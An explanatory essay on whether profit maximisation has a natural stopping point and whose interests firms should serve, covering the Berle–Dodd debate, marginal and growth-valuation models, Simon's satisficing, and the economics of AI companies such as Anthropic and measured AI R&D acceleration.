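# Whether Profit Maximisation Has a Stopping Point, and Whose Interests a Firm Should Serve

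## The two questions and the terms they need

Profit maximisation is the goal of choosing the available course of action that leaves the largest gap between a firm's revenue and its costs. Economists usually assume that firms behave this way, and many executives, investors and lawyers think they should. The American economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known short version of this view in *A Friedman doctrine* (1970), where he wrote that the owners of a business generally want its managers "to make as much money as possible" while following the law and ethical custom.

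A goal of this kind ranks outcomes. A year that ends with $10 million of profit is better than one that ends with $9 million, and $11 million is better still. The ranking has no sum at which managers could call the work done, whereas an engineer can call a bridge finished once it carries its specified load. The first question is therefore whether profit maximisation has a coherent stopping point. The second is whether a firm should serve only the interests of its shareholders or also those of workers, customers, suppliers, neighbours and anyone else its conduct affects (its stakeholders). An answer to either question limits the answers a person can consistently give to the other.

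### Two senses of a stopping point

Suppose a bakery sells every loaf for $4 and pays $200 a day in rent. The first 400 loaves of the day cost $2 each to make. After that the bakers go on overtime, and the cost of each further loaf climbs steadily until the 600th costs $4. The owner who wants the most profit stops at 600, because the next loaf would cost more than it brings in. Her profit for the day is $800.

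That is a stopping point in the sense of an optimum, where no available change would raise profit. If π(a) is the profit from an action a, the optimum is the action a* such that π(a*) ≥ π(a) for every available action a.

Another owner of the same bakery might decide that $600 a day is enough. She reaches it at loaf 400 and goes home. Her stopping point is an amount T, and any action a with π(a) ≥ T is good enough.

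The profit at the optimum can be more or less than the amount that is enough. With T at $600, the owner stops 200 loaves short of the optimum. With T at $1,000, she reaches the optimum and still does not have enough, because no level of output would earn that much at these costs. If the bakery can buy a second oven that would more than pay for itself, the optimum moves, and an owner who maximises profit has to buy it. An owner content with $600 has no such reason to. A firm can therefore operate at its optimum for thirty years while its managers keep looking for the next oven, and their goal never gives them a reason to stop looking. Economists and their critics disagree about whether such an optimum should count as a stopping point.

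### Profit, value and the claim that comes last

Profit is revenue minus all costs in a period, usually a quarter or a year. Accountants subtract wages, materials, rent, interest and tax. Economists also subtract the return the owners could have earned by investing their money elsewhere, and call the result economic profit. If investors have $100 million in a firm and could earn 8 per cent on similar investments, a firm that reports $8 million in profit has an economic profit of zero. One natural candidate for "enough" profit is the amount that just keeps investors willing to supply capital, which is zero economic profit, or $8 million of reported profit in this example.

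Shareholder value is the market value of the shareholders' claims. Buyers of a share pay for the payments they expect to receive from it later, and they count a later payment for less than an earlier one. The reduction is called discounting. At a rate of 10 per cent, $110 a year from now is worth $100 today. In general, if a firm will pay its shareholders D₁ next year, D₂ the year after and so on, and the discount rate is r, then

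V = D₁/(1 + r) + D₂/(1 + r)² + D₃/(1 + r)³ + …

At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a payment of $10 million a year for ever is worth $100 million today. Discounting gives an endless stream of payments a finite value, but it does not limit how high shareholders would like that value to be. A manager who has raised V to $100 million has the same reason as before to raise it to $110 million. Value can also rise while this year's profit falls. Research spending, for example, lowers a company's profit now but may raise its share price. For this reason, people who say that firms should maximise profit often mean that they should maximise shareholder value.

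Shareholders hold what lawyers and economists call the residual claim, which means they are paid last and keep whatever is left. A company with revenue of $100 million that owes $60 million to workers, $20 million to suppliers and $10 million to lenders and the tax office has $10 million left for its shareholders. If those bills stay the same, a 10% fall in revenue leaves shareholders with nothing, and a 10% rise doubles their share. The modern debate begins with an exchange in the early 1930s in which Adolf Berle, a law professor at Columbia, described the shareholder's position as a "primary property right over residual income after expenses are met" (Berle 1932).

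Limited liability means that a shareholder, who holds the residual claim, can lose no more than she paid for her shares. If the company fails while owing more than it owns, its creditors can take its assets but cannot pursue the shareholders for the rest. A contract normally fixes in advance what a lender will receive, and to a large extent what a worker will, but no contract fixes what a shareholder will receive, so her possible gain has no set limit.

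An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and is not included in its price. For example, smoke from a factory may dirty the washing of people who neither work there nor buy from it. The factory does not pay for this damage, so the smoke does not lower its profit.

Directors, whom shareholders ordinarily elect to oversee a company, owe a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for the company and its shareholders. Berle's opponent, E. Merrick Dodd of Harvard, explained where this duty comes from in *For Whom Are Corporate Managers Trustees?* (1932). He started with a man trading alone, who works for his own gain and owes his customers and creditors only what he has agreed to give them. If he hires an agent, the agent also owes him loyalty. On the traditional view, little changes when the business has several owners and is incorporated.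 The owners become stockholders, and the directors are their agents and owe them the same loyalty. Dodd disputed this conclusion. He argued that a corporation is an institution distinct from its stockholders, so its managers can be loyal to it without treating stockholder profit as its only purpose.

### Where the two questions meet

Shareholder primacy is the view that directors should run the firm in the interest of its shareholders. Because no contract caps the shareholders' claim, the view in its usual form gives the firm a goal with no upper limit. The same would be true of a firm whose managers had to push wages as high as possible, so the lack of a limit has little to do with whether shareholders are greedier than other people. But managers ordinarily have to pay wages as a cost and increase the residual that is left for shareholders.

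Critics of shareholder primacy have proposed three kinds of repair, which serve different purposes. A hypothetical paper mill illustrates the differences. Without a filter, the mill makes $12 million a year and does $5 million of damage to fisheries downstream. With a filter, it makes $9 million and does no damage.

One repair is to change what the managers count. If they include the fisheries' losses, the mill scores 7 without a filter and 9 with one, so they install it. Dodd's example was Owen D. Young of General Electric, who in 1929 named three groups with an interest in his company: some fifty thousand stockholders, nearly a hundred thousand workers, and the customers and general public. The count can also change without adding beneficiaries. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's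 proposal that companies serve shareholders' welfare, which here would include any concern the shareholders have for the fisheries. Under either version, the managers still want the highest total, so they should build a second mill if it would raise that total.

Another repair adds a constraint. If the legislature requires filters, the most the mill can make falls from $12 million to $9 million. Dodd saw that a defender of shareholder primacy could accept any amount of such regulation. He conceded that it might limit managers' methods without challenging the proposition that their sole function is to work for the stockholders. Friedman's "rules of the game" are constraints of this kind, since they change the maximum profit a firm can make but do not set a level of profit that is enough.

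A ceiling limits what investors can receive. Suppose the mill's charter sets that limit at $6 million a year. The mill earns at least that much with or without the filter, so the investors no longer have a financial reason to object to it, but nobody yet has a reason to install it. The ceiling does set an amount that is enough, at least for the investors. The idea is old. Dodd reported that English law several centuries ago required businessmen to provide adequate service at reasonable rates, and that the rule survived for carriers and innkeepers and was later extended to railroads and other public utilities. Young said that capital should have "a fair rate of return" because the company could not raise capital otherwise. That reads as a floor at least as much as a ceiling.

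The ceiling also raises the question of whose interests the firm should serve. The mill with a filter earns $3 million more than its investors may have, and somebody has to receive that money. Anyone who thinks there is such a thing as enough profit therefore also has to say who gets the rest, such as workers, customers (through lower prices), the state or a charity. Similarly, someone who thinks the firm should serve everyone it affects has not yet said how much profit is enough, or whether any amount is.

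### From Berle and Dodd to the AI companies

Berle and Dodd debated at a time when the largest American companies had so many shareholders that none could supervise the managers. Berle wanted the courts to treat managers' powers as held in trust. *Should Corporations Serve Shareholders or Society?* (Corporations and Health Watch, 2011) quotes his 1931 argument that managers could use those powers "only for the ratable benefit of all the shareholders", that is, in proportion to their holdings. Dodd shared Berle's worry about managers enriching themselves, but thought it unwise to stress shareholder profit when the public was coming to expect a social service from business as well.

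Although Berle has been labelled the "father of shareholder primacy", his reply accepted Dodd's case as sound economics and social theory. His objection was practical. Without the duty to shareholders, managers' power would become "for all practical purposes absolute", since no other duty was ready to replace it. He wanted to keep the old rule until somebody offered a "clear and reasonably enforceable scheme of responsibilities to someone else". He also saw shareholders as part of a much broader group. Counting bondholders, people with savings in banks and insurance companies, and their families, he estimated that at least half the population depended on corporate securities.

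By 1954 Berle held that practice had settled the argument "squarely in favor of Professor Dodd's contention", according to The New York Review of Books. Managers of that period said they weighed many interests, and the view that they should do so prevailed for some decades before losing ground. *The Rejection of Industrial Democracy by Berle and Means*, a history of the managers' ideology, credits Friedman and two other economists, Michael Jensen and William Meckling, with the ideas behind the shareholder-centred corporation of the 1980s and 1990s. Friedman argued that an executive who pursues social aims at the owners' expense is spending other people's money.

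The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, stated the shareholder view plainly in its *Statement on Corporate Governance* (1997). It said that the "paramount duty" of directors is to stockholders, and that other interests matter as a derivative of that duty. It called balancing stockholders' interests against everyone else's unworkable, because a board would have "no criterion for resolving conflicts". Berle had a different concern, that nobody could hold a board to account if it tried to balance these interests.

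In August 2019 the association reversed its wording. Business Roundtable (2019) announced that 181 chief executives had committed to leading their companies for the benefit of customers, employees, suppliers, communities and shareholders. It is unclear how much this changed. The 1997 text already held that treating employees and customers well serves stockholders in the long run, and the 2019 text, published as Business Roundtable's *Purpose of a Corporation*, describes the long-term interests of all the groups as "inseparable", which would leave nothing to balance. The executives did not weight the five groups' interests or specify what return to shareholders would be enough. In a newspaper advertisement, Business Roundtable's *Statement on the Purpose of a Corporation* (2019), they added that boards must remain firmly committed to their fiduciary duties to shareholders. A backlash followed,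 and many companies have since retreated from their social and environmental commitments (*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*).

By then a few founders had gone further than any statement of principles. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory with the declared aim of benefiting humanity. Seven people who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. Both are now public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must weigh other interests along with the shareholders' financial ones. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the purpose in the company's charter as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Anthropic's directors must balance that purpose against the financial interests of stockholders and the interests of those whom the company's conduct materially affects.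 The Business Roundtable had called that kind of balancing unworkable in 1997, when the groups its executives considered were all much smaller than humanity.

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), at a valuation that The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) puts at about $2 trillion. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned buyers that "we cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose", a line a columnist highlighted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, says in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that she expects the real test to come if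 the public benefit "becomes costly".

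## The view that the profit-maximising output is itself the stopping point

Economists usually answer that profit maximisation already gives a firm a stopping point. The firm should expand until it reaches its profit-maximising output, as the bakery did when it baked 600 loaves, and its managers do not need a separate idea of how much profit is enough.

### The marginal rule

Marginal revenue is what one more unit adds to a firm's revenue, and marginal cost is what it adds to the firm's costs. Making another unit raises profit while marginal revenue is higher and lowers it once marginal cost is higher, so profit is greatest where the two are equal. The bakery reached that point because its marginal cost rose while the price of a loaf stayed at $4. A firm that has to lower its price to sell more can reach it even if its marginal cost never rises.

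Suppose such a firm can sell q units a day at a price of 100 − q dollars, and each unit costs $20 to make. Its daily profit is

π(q) = (100 − q)q − 20q = 80q − q²

Profit can be written as 1,600 − (q − 40)², where q is the number of units. A square is never negative, so profit cannot exceed $1,600, and the firm earns that only at 40 units, where the price is $60. At 39 or 41 units it earns $1,599. The marginal rule also gives 40 units, because that is where marginal revenue, 100 − 2q, equals the marginal cost of $20.

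If demand rises so that the price becomes 200 − q, profit becomes 180q − q², or 8,100 − (q − 90)². The firm now stops at 90 units and earns $8,100.

Defenders of the rule can reply that the stopping point ought to move when the opportunity grows, even if that may make it look less like a stop. After the rise in demand, a firm that stayed at 40 units would be refusing a customer willing to pay $159 for something that costs $20 to make. An owner in the original market who decided that $1,000 a day was enough would stop at 16 units, although the next customer would pay $83. The owner and the customer both lose when such a sale does not happen, and nobody gains unless the product harms third parties.

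That argument supports going past 40 units as well as past 16. The 41st customer would pay $59, nearly three times what her unit costs to make. The firm turns her away because serving her would mean cutting the price by $1 for the other forty customers, so it would lose $40 to make $39. Stopping at 40 units is best for the owner, but customers would be better served at 80, where the price falls to the cost of production.

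The size of the profit has no effect on where the firm stops. If its landlord starts charging a fixed $1,000 a day, profit falls from $1,600 to $600, but the best output is still 40. A 25 per cent tax on the original profit would leave the owner $1,200 and would not change the best output. A rich owner and an owner deep in debt would both choose 40 if they knew their demand and costs, though learning these takes costly search in practice.

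### When a maximum exists

The rule works only if profit has a peak. Profit can peak because of diminishing returns, where each addition to a firm's inputs yields less extra output than the one before, so marginal cost rises. It can also peak because of falling demand, as in the example, where every unit cost the same.

A firm with neither is a price-taker, meaning it is too small to affect the market price, and has constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling all its inputs doubles its output. If each unit costs $20 however many the firm makes, it does best to make nothing at a market price of $15. At $20, it earns zero profit at every output. At $25, it earns $5 per unit, so it could always earn more by producing more. *Firm and Market Supply*, a set of lecture notes from Florida International University, analyses a similar firm that needs three units of input for each unit of output.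 Its greatest possible profit is zero if three units of input cost at least as much as one unit of output sells for, and infinite if they cost less.

The general result appears in *Microeconomic Theory*, the graduate textbook by Andreu Mas-Colell, Michael Whinston and Jerry Green, which groups constant and increasing returns together as nondecreasing returns. *Production*, a set of notes that follows the textbook, defines nondecreasing returns to mean that a firm can scale up any feasible production plan by any factor α ≥ 1. If a plan earns a profit of π > 0, then α times that plan earns απ at the same prices, and α has no upper limit. A price-taking firm with nondecreasing returns therefore either cannot make a profit or has no most profitable plan. *Production with Constant Returns*, a textbook chapter, reaches the same conclusion in the same way.

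With increasing returns, the marginal rule can give the wrong answer. Suppose x units of input produce x² units of output, and each unit of output sells for $1 while each unit of input costs $10. Profit is x² − 10x. Marginal revenue equals marginal cost at x = 5, where the firm loses $25, the most it can lose. Above 10 units it makes a profit, which is $200 at 20 units and $1,200 at 40. Mynbaev (1998), in *Profit Maximization and the Threshold Price*, studied price-taking firms whose returns do not steadily diminish, and found that as the output price rises, there may be an "explosive increase" in profit at what he calls the threshold price.

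Since no firm earns infinite profit, the result shows that a firm in this position cannot remain a price-taker. If it keeps growing, it will eventually push down the price of its product or bid up the price of its inputs. Profit can then have a maximum even though average cost falls with scale. If the firm in the earlier example, which sells at 100 − q, has an average cost of 20 − 0.2q dollars a unit, its profit is 80q − 0.8q², so it stops at 50 units and earns $2,000. It produces more than before but still stops, because each extra unit lowers the price by $1 and the average cost by only 20 cents. If average cost fell faster than the price did, the firm would have no reason to stop.

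This matters because rising costs may be less common than textbooks suggest. The economist Steve Keen, a critic of the standard theory, claims that studies of actual firms have found constant or falling marginal cost in the great majority. His *Profit Maximization in the Real World* names Alan Blinder as the last economist to discover this. Even if Keen overstates the case by calling the result universal, it would make the bakery's overtime an unusual reason to stop. The 80q − q² example would still hold, because its costs are constant. But customers and rivals would then limit most firms, and a firm that found a way to keep demand growing could keep raising the output at which it stops.

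### Growth and discounting

A firm also has to decide how much to invest in projects that cost money now and bring in revenue later. A project's net present value is its discounted future revenue minus its cost. At a discount rate of 8 per cent, a project that costs $100 million and returns $110 million in a year has a net present value of about $1.9 million. If it returned $107 million, its net present value would be about minus $0.9 million. The rule is to undertake every project whose net present value is positive. A company whose possible projects return 20, 12, 9 and 6 per cent should carry out the first three and stop, because its shareholders can earn more than 6 per cent elsewhere if it pays the money out to them.

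The stop in this case depends on the company running out of good projects. A standard formula shows what happens if it never does. Let a company pay its shareholders D next year, and let the payment grow at a constant rate g for ever. Then

V = D/(1 + r) + D(1 + g)/(1 + r)² + D(1 + g)²/(1 + r)³ + … = D/(r − g)

provided that g is less than r. With D at $10 million and r at 8 per cent, the company is worth $200 million if g is 3 per cent and $1,000 million if g is 7 per cent. At 7.9 per cent it is worth $10 billion. At 8 per cent, growth exactly cancels discounting. Every future payment adds about $9.3 million to the value today, and the payments never end, so the sum is not finite.

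At that point directors can no longer choose between plans by maximising value. One plan might pay $10 million next year and grow by 9 per cent a year for ever. Another might pay nothing for twenty years and then grow by 10 per cent a year for ever. At a discount rate of 8 per cent neither plan has a finite value, so directors cannot use the formula to work out which is worth more.

The economist David Durand connected this problem with an old puzzle about gambling in "Growth Stocks and the Petersburg Paradox" (1957). In the St Petersburg game, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, a player flips a fair coin until it comes up tails and wins $2ⁿ if that takes n flips. She has a half chance of $2, a quarter chance of $4, an eighth chance of $8 and so on. Each possible outcome adds $1 to the expected payoff, which is therefore infinite. Yet people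 will typically pay only $2 to $25 to play, according to Eisdorfer and Giaccotto's *The St. Petersburg Paradox and Capital Asset Pricing* (2014).

Durand made the game equivalent to a share by changing the coin's odds and the prizes. In his version the game ends at each toss with probability r/(1 + r), which is about 7.4 per cent when r is 8 per cent. A player who survives the first toss receives D, one who survives the second receives a further D(1 + g), and so on. The chance of surviving t tosses is 1/(1 + r)ᵗ, which is also the factor by which an investor discounts a payment due in t years. The expected payoff is therefore D/(r − g), and it becomes infinite under the same condition as the value of the share. Durand concluded that the problem "offers no great hope of a satisfactory solution", as quoted by the investor Benjamin Graham (1957).

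Later work offers more hope. Shapley (1972), in *The Petersburg Paradox*, argued that no rational person would accept the original game because none would believe the payoff. An investor has similar grounds for doubting a company that promises to grow at 8 per cent for ever. If the company now pays out $10 million a year, in an economy that produces $30 trillion and grows at 3 per cent, payments growing at the promised rate will exceed the economy's output in a little over three centuries.

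Eisdorfer and Giaccotto point to competition, which limits growth much sooner. Success attracts competitors, who pull a company's growth down towards that of the economy. In their model, growth may be very high now but drifts back to a long-run average, and that average matters far more to the company's value than the current rate. Suppose a company's payments start at $10 million, grow by 50 per cent a year until the tenth payment, and grow by 3 per cent a year from then on. At a discount rate of 8 per cent, the company is worth about $4.3 billion, and six-sevenths of that comes from the payments after the tenth. In their model, the value is finite however fast the company grows at first, as long as its long-run growth stays below a ceiling. Using American market data from 1927 to 2010, and assuming that growth returns to its average at once, they put the ceiling between 7.2 and 15.3 per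 cent a year, depending on how closely the company's growth follows the market. They add that no firm could be expected to grow at such rates permanently.

### Whether AI development strains these conditions

The companies building advanced AI are spending as if their stopping point were a long way off. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the computing commitments in Anthropic's October 2026 registration statement at roughly $800 billion. He also quotes a narrower Wall Street Journal figure of around $450 billion for cloud-computing agreements over seven to ten years. These include $111 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $31 billion for Microsoft, which Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic's revenue in the twelve months to September was $35 billion.

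Commitments of this kind shift the optimum but do not remove it, because a payment that a company owes regardless of use is no longer part of the cost of making one more unit. Suppose the firm in the example expects demand of 200 − q and pays in advance for 90 units at $20 each, but demand turns out to be only 100 − q. An extra unit now costs nothing, so the firm sells 50 units instead of the 40 it would have sold without the contract. It takes in $2,500 and has already spent $1,800, so it earns $700 instead of $1,600. Large commitments are therefore evidence of how much demand Anthropic expects, but they also give it a reason to sell more than it otherwise would if that expectation is too high.

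A harder problem for the textbook answer is that AI companies use their product to make the next version of it. A better AI model can write code and run experiments for its successor, whereas a bakery does not invent better ovens by baking more bread. According to Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, revenue also buys more computing power, which "keeps the flywheel going". He puts the growth in the leading companies' revenue at 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and an annualised 8 times in 2026. In the example, selling 40 units this year might raise demand to 200 − q next year and move the stopping point to 90. Each year would still have an optimum, but there might be no final one. According to thezvi, "closing the loop", so that AI improves itself, is the core of the business plan in Anthropic's filing.

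The best outside evidence on this feedback is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, internal data and access to staff for about eleven weeks. The researchers tracked an index that combines the models' scores on many tests. They estimated that it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. They were confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train the models, was not the cause, and thought that Anthropic's own use of AI probably explained most of the acceleration. They also saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress in the next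 twelve months.

If the same growth in training compute now produces about twice the progress, returns to compute did not diminish over that year. The evidence supports little more than that. METR judges that the true acceleration could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times, as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the work and was not confident in the final one. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes that the gain may also hold only for "well-specified tasks". METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check the point that matters most here. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions, saying the details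 were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster.

A reply to METR came from Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more of it. Tadepalli uses a model in which

progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

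where the labour may be human or AI. Once he allows for the extra computing power, the share of the acceleration that he attributes to AI falls from METR's 80 per cent to less than half. Under this formula, doubling the labour alone speeds up progress by about 46 per cent, and doubling the pace with no extra computing power would take about 3.5 times the labour. Doubling both inputs doubles the pace. Research therefore has diminishing returns to labour by itself and constant returns to the two together, so the textbook problem of the price-taker with constant returns comes back only if Anthropic can go on buying computing power without driving up its price.

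It probably cannot do so indefinitely. *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* (O'Shei, 2026), a software developer's post, argues that faster coding only moves the delay to the hardware, since testing an idea still takes electricity, clean data and time on a cluster of chips. The post offers no measurements, but its reasoning agrees with Tadepalli's formula. METR's twelve months are also short compared with contracts that run for up to ten years.

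AI companies also have to find buyers for better models. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 45 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, which thezvi counts as a slowdown, and Todd observes that competition from open-source models holds prices down. Revenue cannot grow eightfold every year for long, because four years of such growth would take Anthropic's from $35 billion to more than $140 trillion, which exceeds the world's current annual output. The investors who valued the company at about $2 trillion in November must have expected its growth to fall below their discount rate eventually, because otherwise the formula would have given no finite price.

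Rivals reduce what each company can earn, but they do not make the industry as a whole stop sooner. Suppose three identical firms share the original market, in which the price is 100 minus their combined output, and each chooses its best output given what the other two make. Each then produces 20 units and earns $400. Together they produce 60 units and earn $1,200, whereas a single firm would have stopped at 40 units and earned $1,600. Each firm is at its optimum, so none would gain by cutting back alone. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic's filing describes a similar position, since it warns that the company will lose to its competitors if it fails to close the loop.

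## The view that firms stop at a satisfactory profit

The firm that faces a price of 100 − q dollars earns the most at 40 units, but its managers can work that out only if they know what customers would pay at other outputs, and real managers seldom know this. The American social scientist Herbert Simon, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978, concluded that economists needed a different account of how firms choose, in which managers look for a result that is good enough and stop when they find one.

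### How a search ends

Simon met the problem in Milwaukee in 1934–5, where the school board and the public works department jointly managed the city's playgrounds. The two agencies kept disagreeing about how to divide spending between maintenance and supervising children's play. Simon had learned from his economics books that the agencies should move money from one use to the other until the last dollar spent on each did equal good. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) explained that they could not, because nobody could measure what a dollar achieved in either use. To maximise, a person has to know every option, know or work out what each would lead to, and compare the results on a single scale.

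Simon's 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* describes a procedure that needs much less knowledge than maximising. The decision-maker sets a standard, which psychologists call an aspiration level, examines the options one at a time and takes the first that meets it. Simon called this satisficing.

Simon's example was a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. An obvious objection is that she would surely prefer $25,000 to $16,000, even though both would satisfy her. Simon replied that she may never have both offers at once. If buyers come one after another, she has to accept or refuse $16,000 before she knows whether anyone will offer more.

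The example firm's managers are in a similar position if they know their costs but not their demand. Suppose they want $1,000 a day. They try 10 units and earn $700, then try 20 and earn $1,200. They stop there and never learn that 40 units would have earned $1,600.

The method can greatly reduce the effort of searching. Simon tried a version of it on two positions from the middle of a chess game. The next sixteen moves, eight by each player, could go about 10²⁴ ways. Because he looked for a clearly winning position instead of the best possible one, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play. The method also works for goals that have no common unit. A person comparing jobs by salary, climate and prestige can set a minimum for each and take the first job that meets all three, without deciding how much salary a better climate is worth.

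In *Peak performance*, written shortly after Simon's death, John Kay retells an analogy that Simon liked to use. Someone who wants to reach the highest point in England has to survey the whole country, because even at the top of Scafell Pike she cannot know that there is nothing higher elsewhere. Someone who only wants to reach the top of a hill can keep walking uphill until the ground stops rising. Kay calls this satisficing, but it differs from what Simon described in 1955. In the example, a firm that keeps raising output as long as its profit rises will reach 40 units, whereas the managers who wanted $1,000 stopped halfway.

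### Targets that follow results

Richard Cyert and James March, who had worked with Simon on studies of company decisions, built these ideas into a theory of the firm in 1963. *Performance Feedback Theory*, a summary of the research that followed, describes their proposal that a firm seeks satisfactory rather than maximum performance. Managers search for alternatives when results fall short of the target, and become more attached to what they are already doing when results exceed it.

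Cyert and March also dropped the assumption that a firm has a single goal. In their theory, as Machlup (1967) describes it in *Theories of the Firm*, members of the firm bargain over targets for production, inventory, sales, market share and profit, and press for each with varying force. Profit is then one of five standards a plan has to meet.

A firm can tolerate such compromises because it usually has slack, meaning more resources than it needs to keep everyone involved. Suppose a company takes in $100 million and could keep its workers, suppliers, lenders and shareholders for $92 million. The other $8 million may go on generous wages, dividends that nobody demanded, or prices lower than customers would have accepted. In a bad year managers can withdraw these benefits before anyone leaves. Augier (2009), in *Cyert, March and the Carnegie School*, notes that changes in slack partly regulate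 how much a firm searches.

Slack can also affect whose interests the firm serves. In the standard theory, the owners get all the profit. Simon pointed out that a theory of the firm as an organisation requires only that revenue be enough to keep each group willing to stay, and does not predict who gets the surplus. Where competition is weak, workers and owners can bargain over it.

The theory still has to explain where the target comes from. Luo and Shinkle (2024) list three reference points in Cyert and March's account, which are the firm's past target, its past performance and the past performance of comparable firms. A simple rule that uses the first two is

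new target = old target + ½ × (actual profit − old target).

Suppose a firm starts with a target of 100 and earns 120, 140 and 160 in successive years. Its target rises to 110, then 125, then 142.5. The firm beats its target every year, so its managers always have grounds to be satisfied, but the profit needed to satisfy them has grown by more than 40 per cent in three years. If profit keeps rising by 20 a year, the target will also rise without limit. If profit instead falls to 80 in the fourth year, the firm misses its target by 62.5 and has to start searching, although 80 would have been only 20 short of its first target.

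Under this rule a firm could still stop searching permanently. If its profit stays at 160, the target rises towards 160 but never passes it, so the managers have no reason to search again. Most firms cannot settle in this way if they compare themselves with other firms. If every firm aims to earn at least the industry average, some fall short whenever profits differ. Those firms search, and if they succeed they raise the average that the others have to meet.

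Simon suggested that a person's aspirations rise when she finds satisfactory options easily and fall when she does not. This makes his theory workable, since someone who set an impossible standard would otherwise search for ever. But it also means that a firm's aspiration level mostly reflects what the firm has been able to get. That level gives managers a reason to stop today, but it does not permanently limit what they will want.

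### Saving on search and having enough

A person may accept a satisfactory option because looking for a better one would take too much time, effort or money, or because she does not want anything better. She has decided that some amount is enough only if she stops for the second reason.

The first motive is open to a maximiser. Suppose a company is looking for a buyer for a patent, each offer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and finding another buyer costs 2. If the company already has an offer of z, one more search will on average improve it by

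(100 − z)²/200.

If the company has an offer of 70, the expected improvement from another search is 4.5, so it should search again, but at 90 the expected improvement is only 0.5, so it should stop. The expected improvement equals the cost of another search when (100 − z)² = 400, so z = 80. A company that wants as much money as possible should therefore accept the first offer of 80 or more. On average, it will make five searches at a total cost of 10 and accept an offer of 90, leaving it with 80. The economist Martin Weitzman extended this kind of rule to searches in which the options differ in cost and likely payoff.

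The least the company will accept depends on the cost of searching. At a cost of 0.5 it would follow the rule by holding out for at least 90, and if searching were free it would refuse anything below 100. Managers who simply thought 80 was enough would accept 80 in either case. An outsider who saw only that the company accepted 83 might mistake its managers for people who are that easily satisfied.

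Simon knew that a maximiser could have a stopping rule. In an appendix to the 1955 paper, he worked out the house seller's best acceptance price, which equals what she can expect to get by refusing and carrying on. He objected that she would need almost complete knowledge of future offers to calculate it. A real seller starts with a high price, watches the offers come in, and adjusts. In 1961, George Stigler published a theory in which buyers search until the cost of another search equals its return. Simon thought Stigler had put the idea of search back into "the old bottle of classical utility maximization".

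Simon nevertheless accepted that, in the long run, people whose aspirations adjust to experience might make the same choices as a maximiser who accounts for the resources used in searching. His theory is therefore mainly about limiting search. The house seller in his example would choose $25,000 over $16,000 if both were offered at once, and the theory does not imply that a company would turn down extra profit that took no effort. The bakery owner who goes home after making $600 has a different motive. Simon's theory allows for this motive but does not explain it.

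### Whether competition removes satisfied firms

Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman argued that economists can keep assuming firms maximise profit even if no manager tries to. Firms that happen to come close to the greatest possible profit prosper and grow, while the rest lose money and disappear. After enough time, economists can treat the survivors as if they had maximised on purpose.

How well this works depends on how much competition the firm faces. If rivals have pushed the price down to the lowest cost at which anyone can produce, the best-run firm earns zero economic profit and every other firm makes a loss, so satisfactory profit and maximum profit are the same. The firm that sells at 100 − q, however, makes some profit at any output between 0 and 80 units, so its managers could stop almost anywhere in that range and remain in business. As Simon put it, the condition for survival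 is "positive profits rather than maximum profits".

A firm that earns less might still lose ground to one that earns more. Suppose two firms start at the same size and reinvest everything they make. One earns 12 per cent a year on its capital, and the other, whose managers are content with less, earns 8 per cent. After twenty years the second firm has more than quadrupled in size, but the first is about twice as large as the second. The more profitable firm gains ground slowly, and only if it reinvests its profits. If it pays them out to shareholders instead, it does not take customers from its rivals.

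Sidney Winter, another economist, replied to the selection argument by asking when it would fail. It holds only if profitable firms expand and keep behaving in the way that made them profitable. But a firm that follows a fixed habit may charge the best price this year by luck and a poor one next year, after its costs have changed. Different firms then do well in different years, and those that come closest to maximising over the whole period may never take over the industry.

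In his presidential address to the American Economic Association, Machlup defended the assumption that firms maximise profit without claiming that real firms do so. He compared the theory of the firm to a theory of overtaking on a highway. A theorist might describe a driver as estimating the speeds of three vehicles and the distances between them, whereas an actual driver "sizes up" the situation and goes. The theory can still predict that fog will slow the traffic, though not how fast Mr X will drive. In the same way, economists can use an imaginary maximising firm to predict how higher wages will affect the price of cotton textiles, without supposing that any textile company resembles it.

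Machlup listed twelve reasons why real managers might depart from maximum profit, including leisure, prestige, a wish to serve society and a fear of annoying colleagues. He doubted that any of them would reverse a prediction about a competitive industry. If a new tariff keeps out foreign goods, for example, managers may respond to the easier conditions by taking longer coffee breaks and playing more golf. The industry's output will then rise a little less than it otherwise would, but it will still rise.

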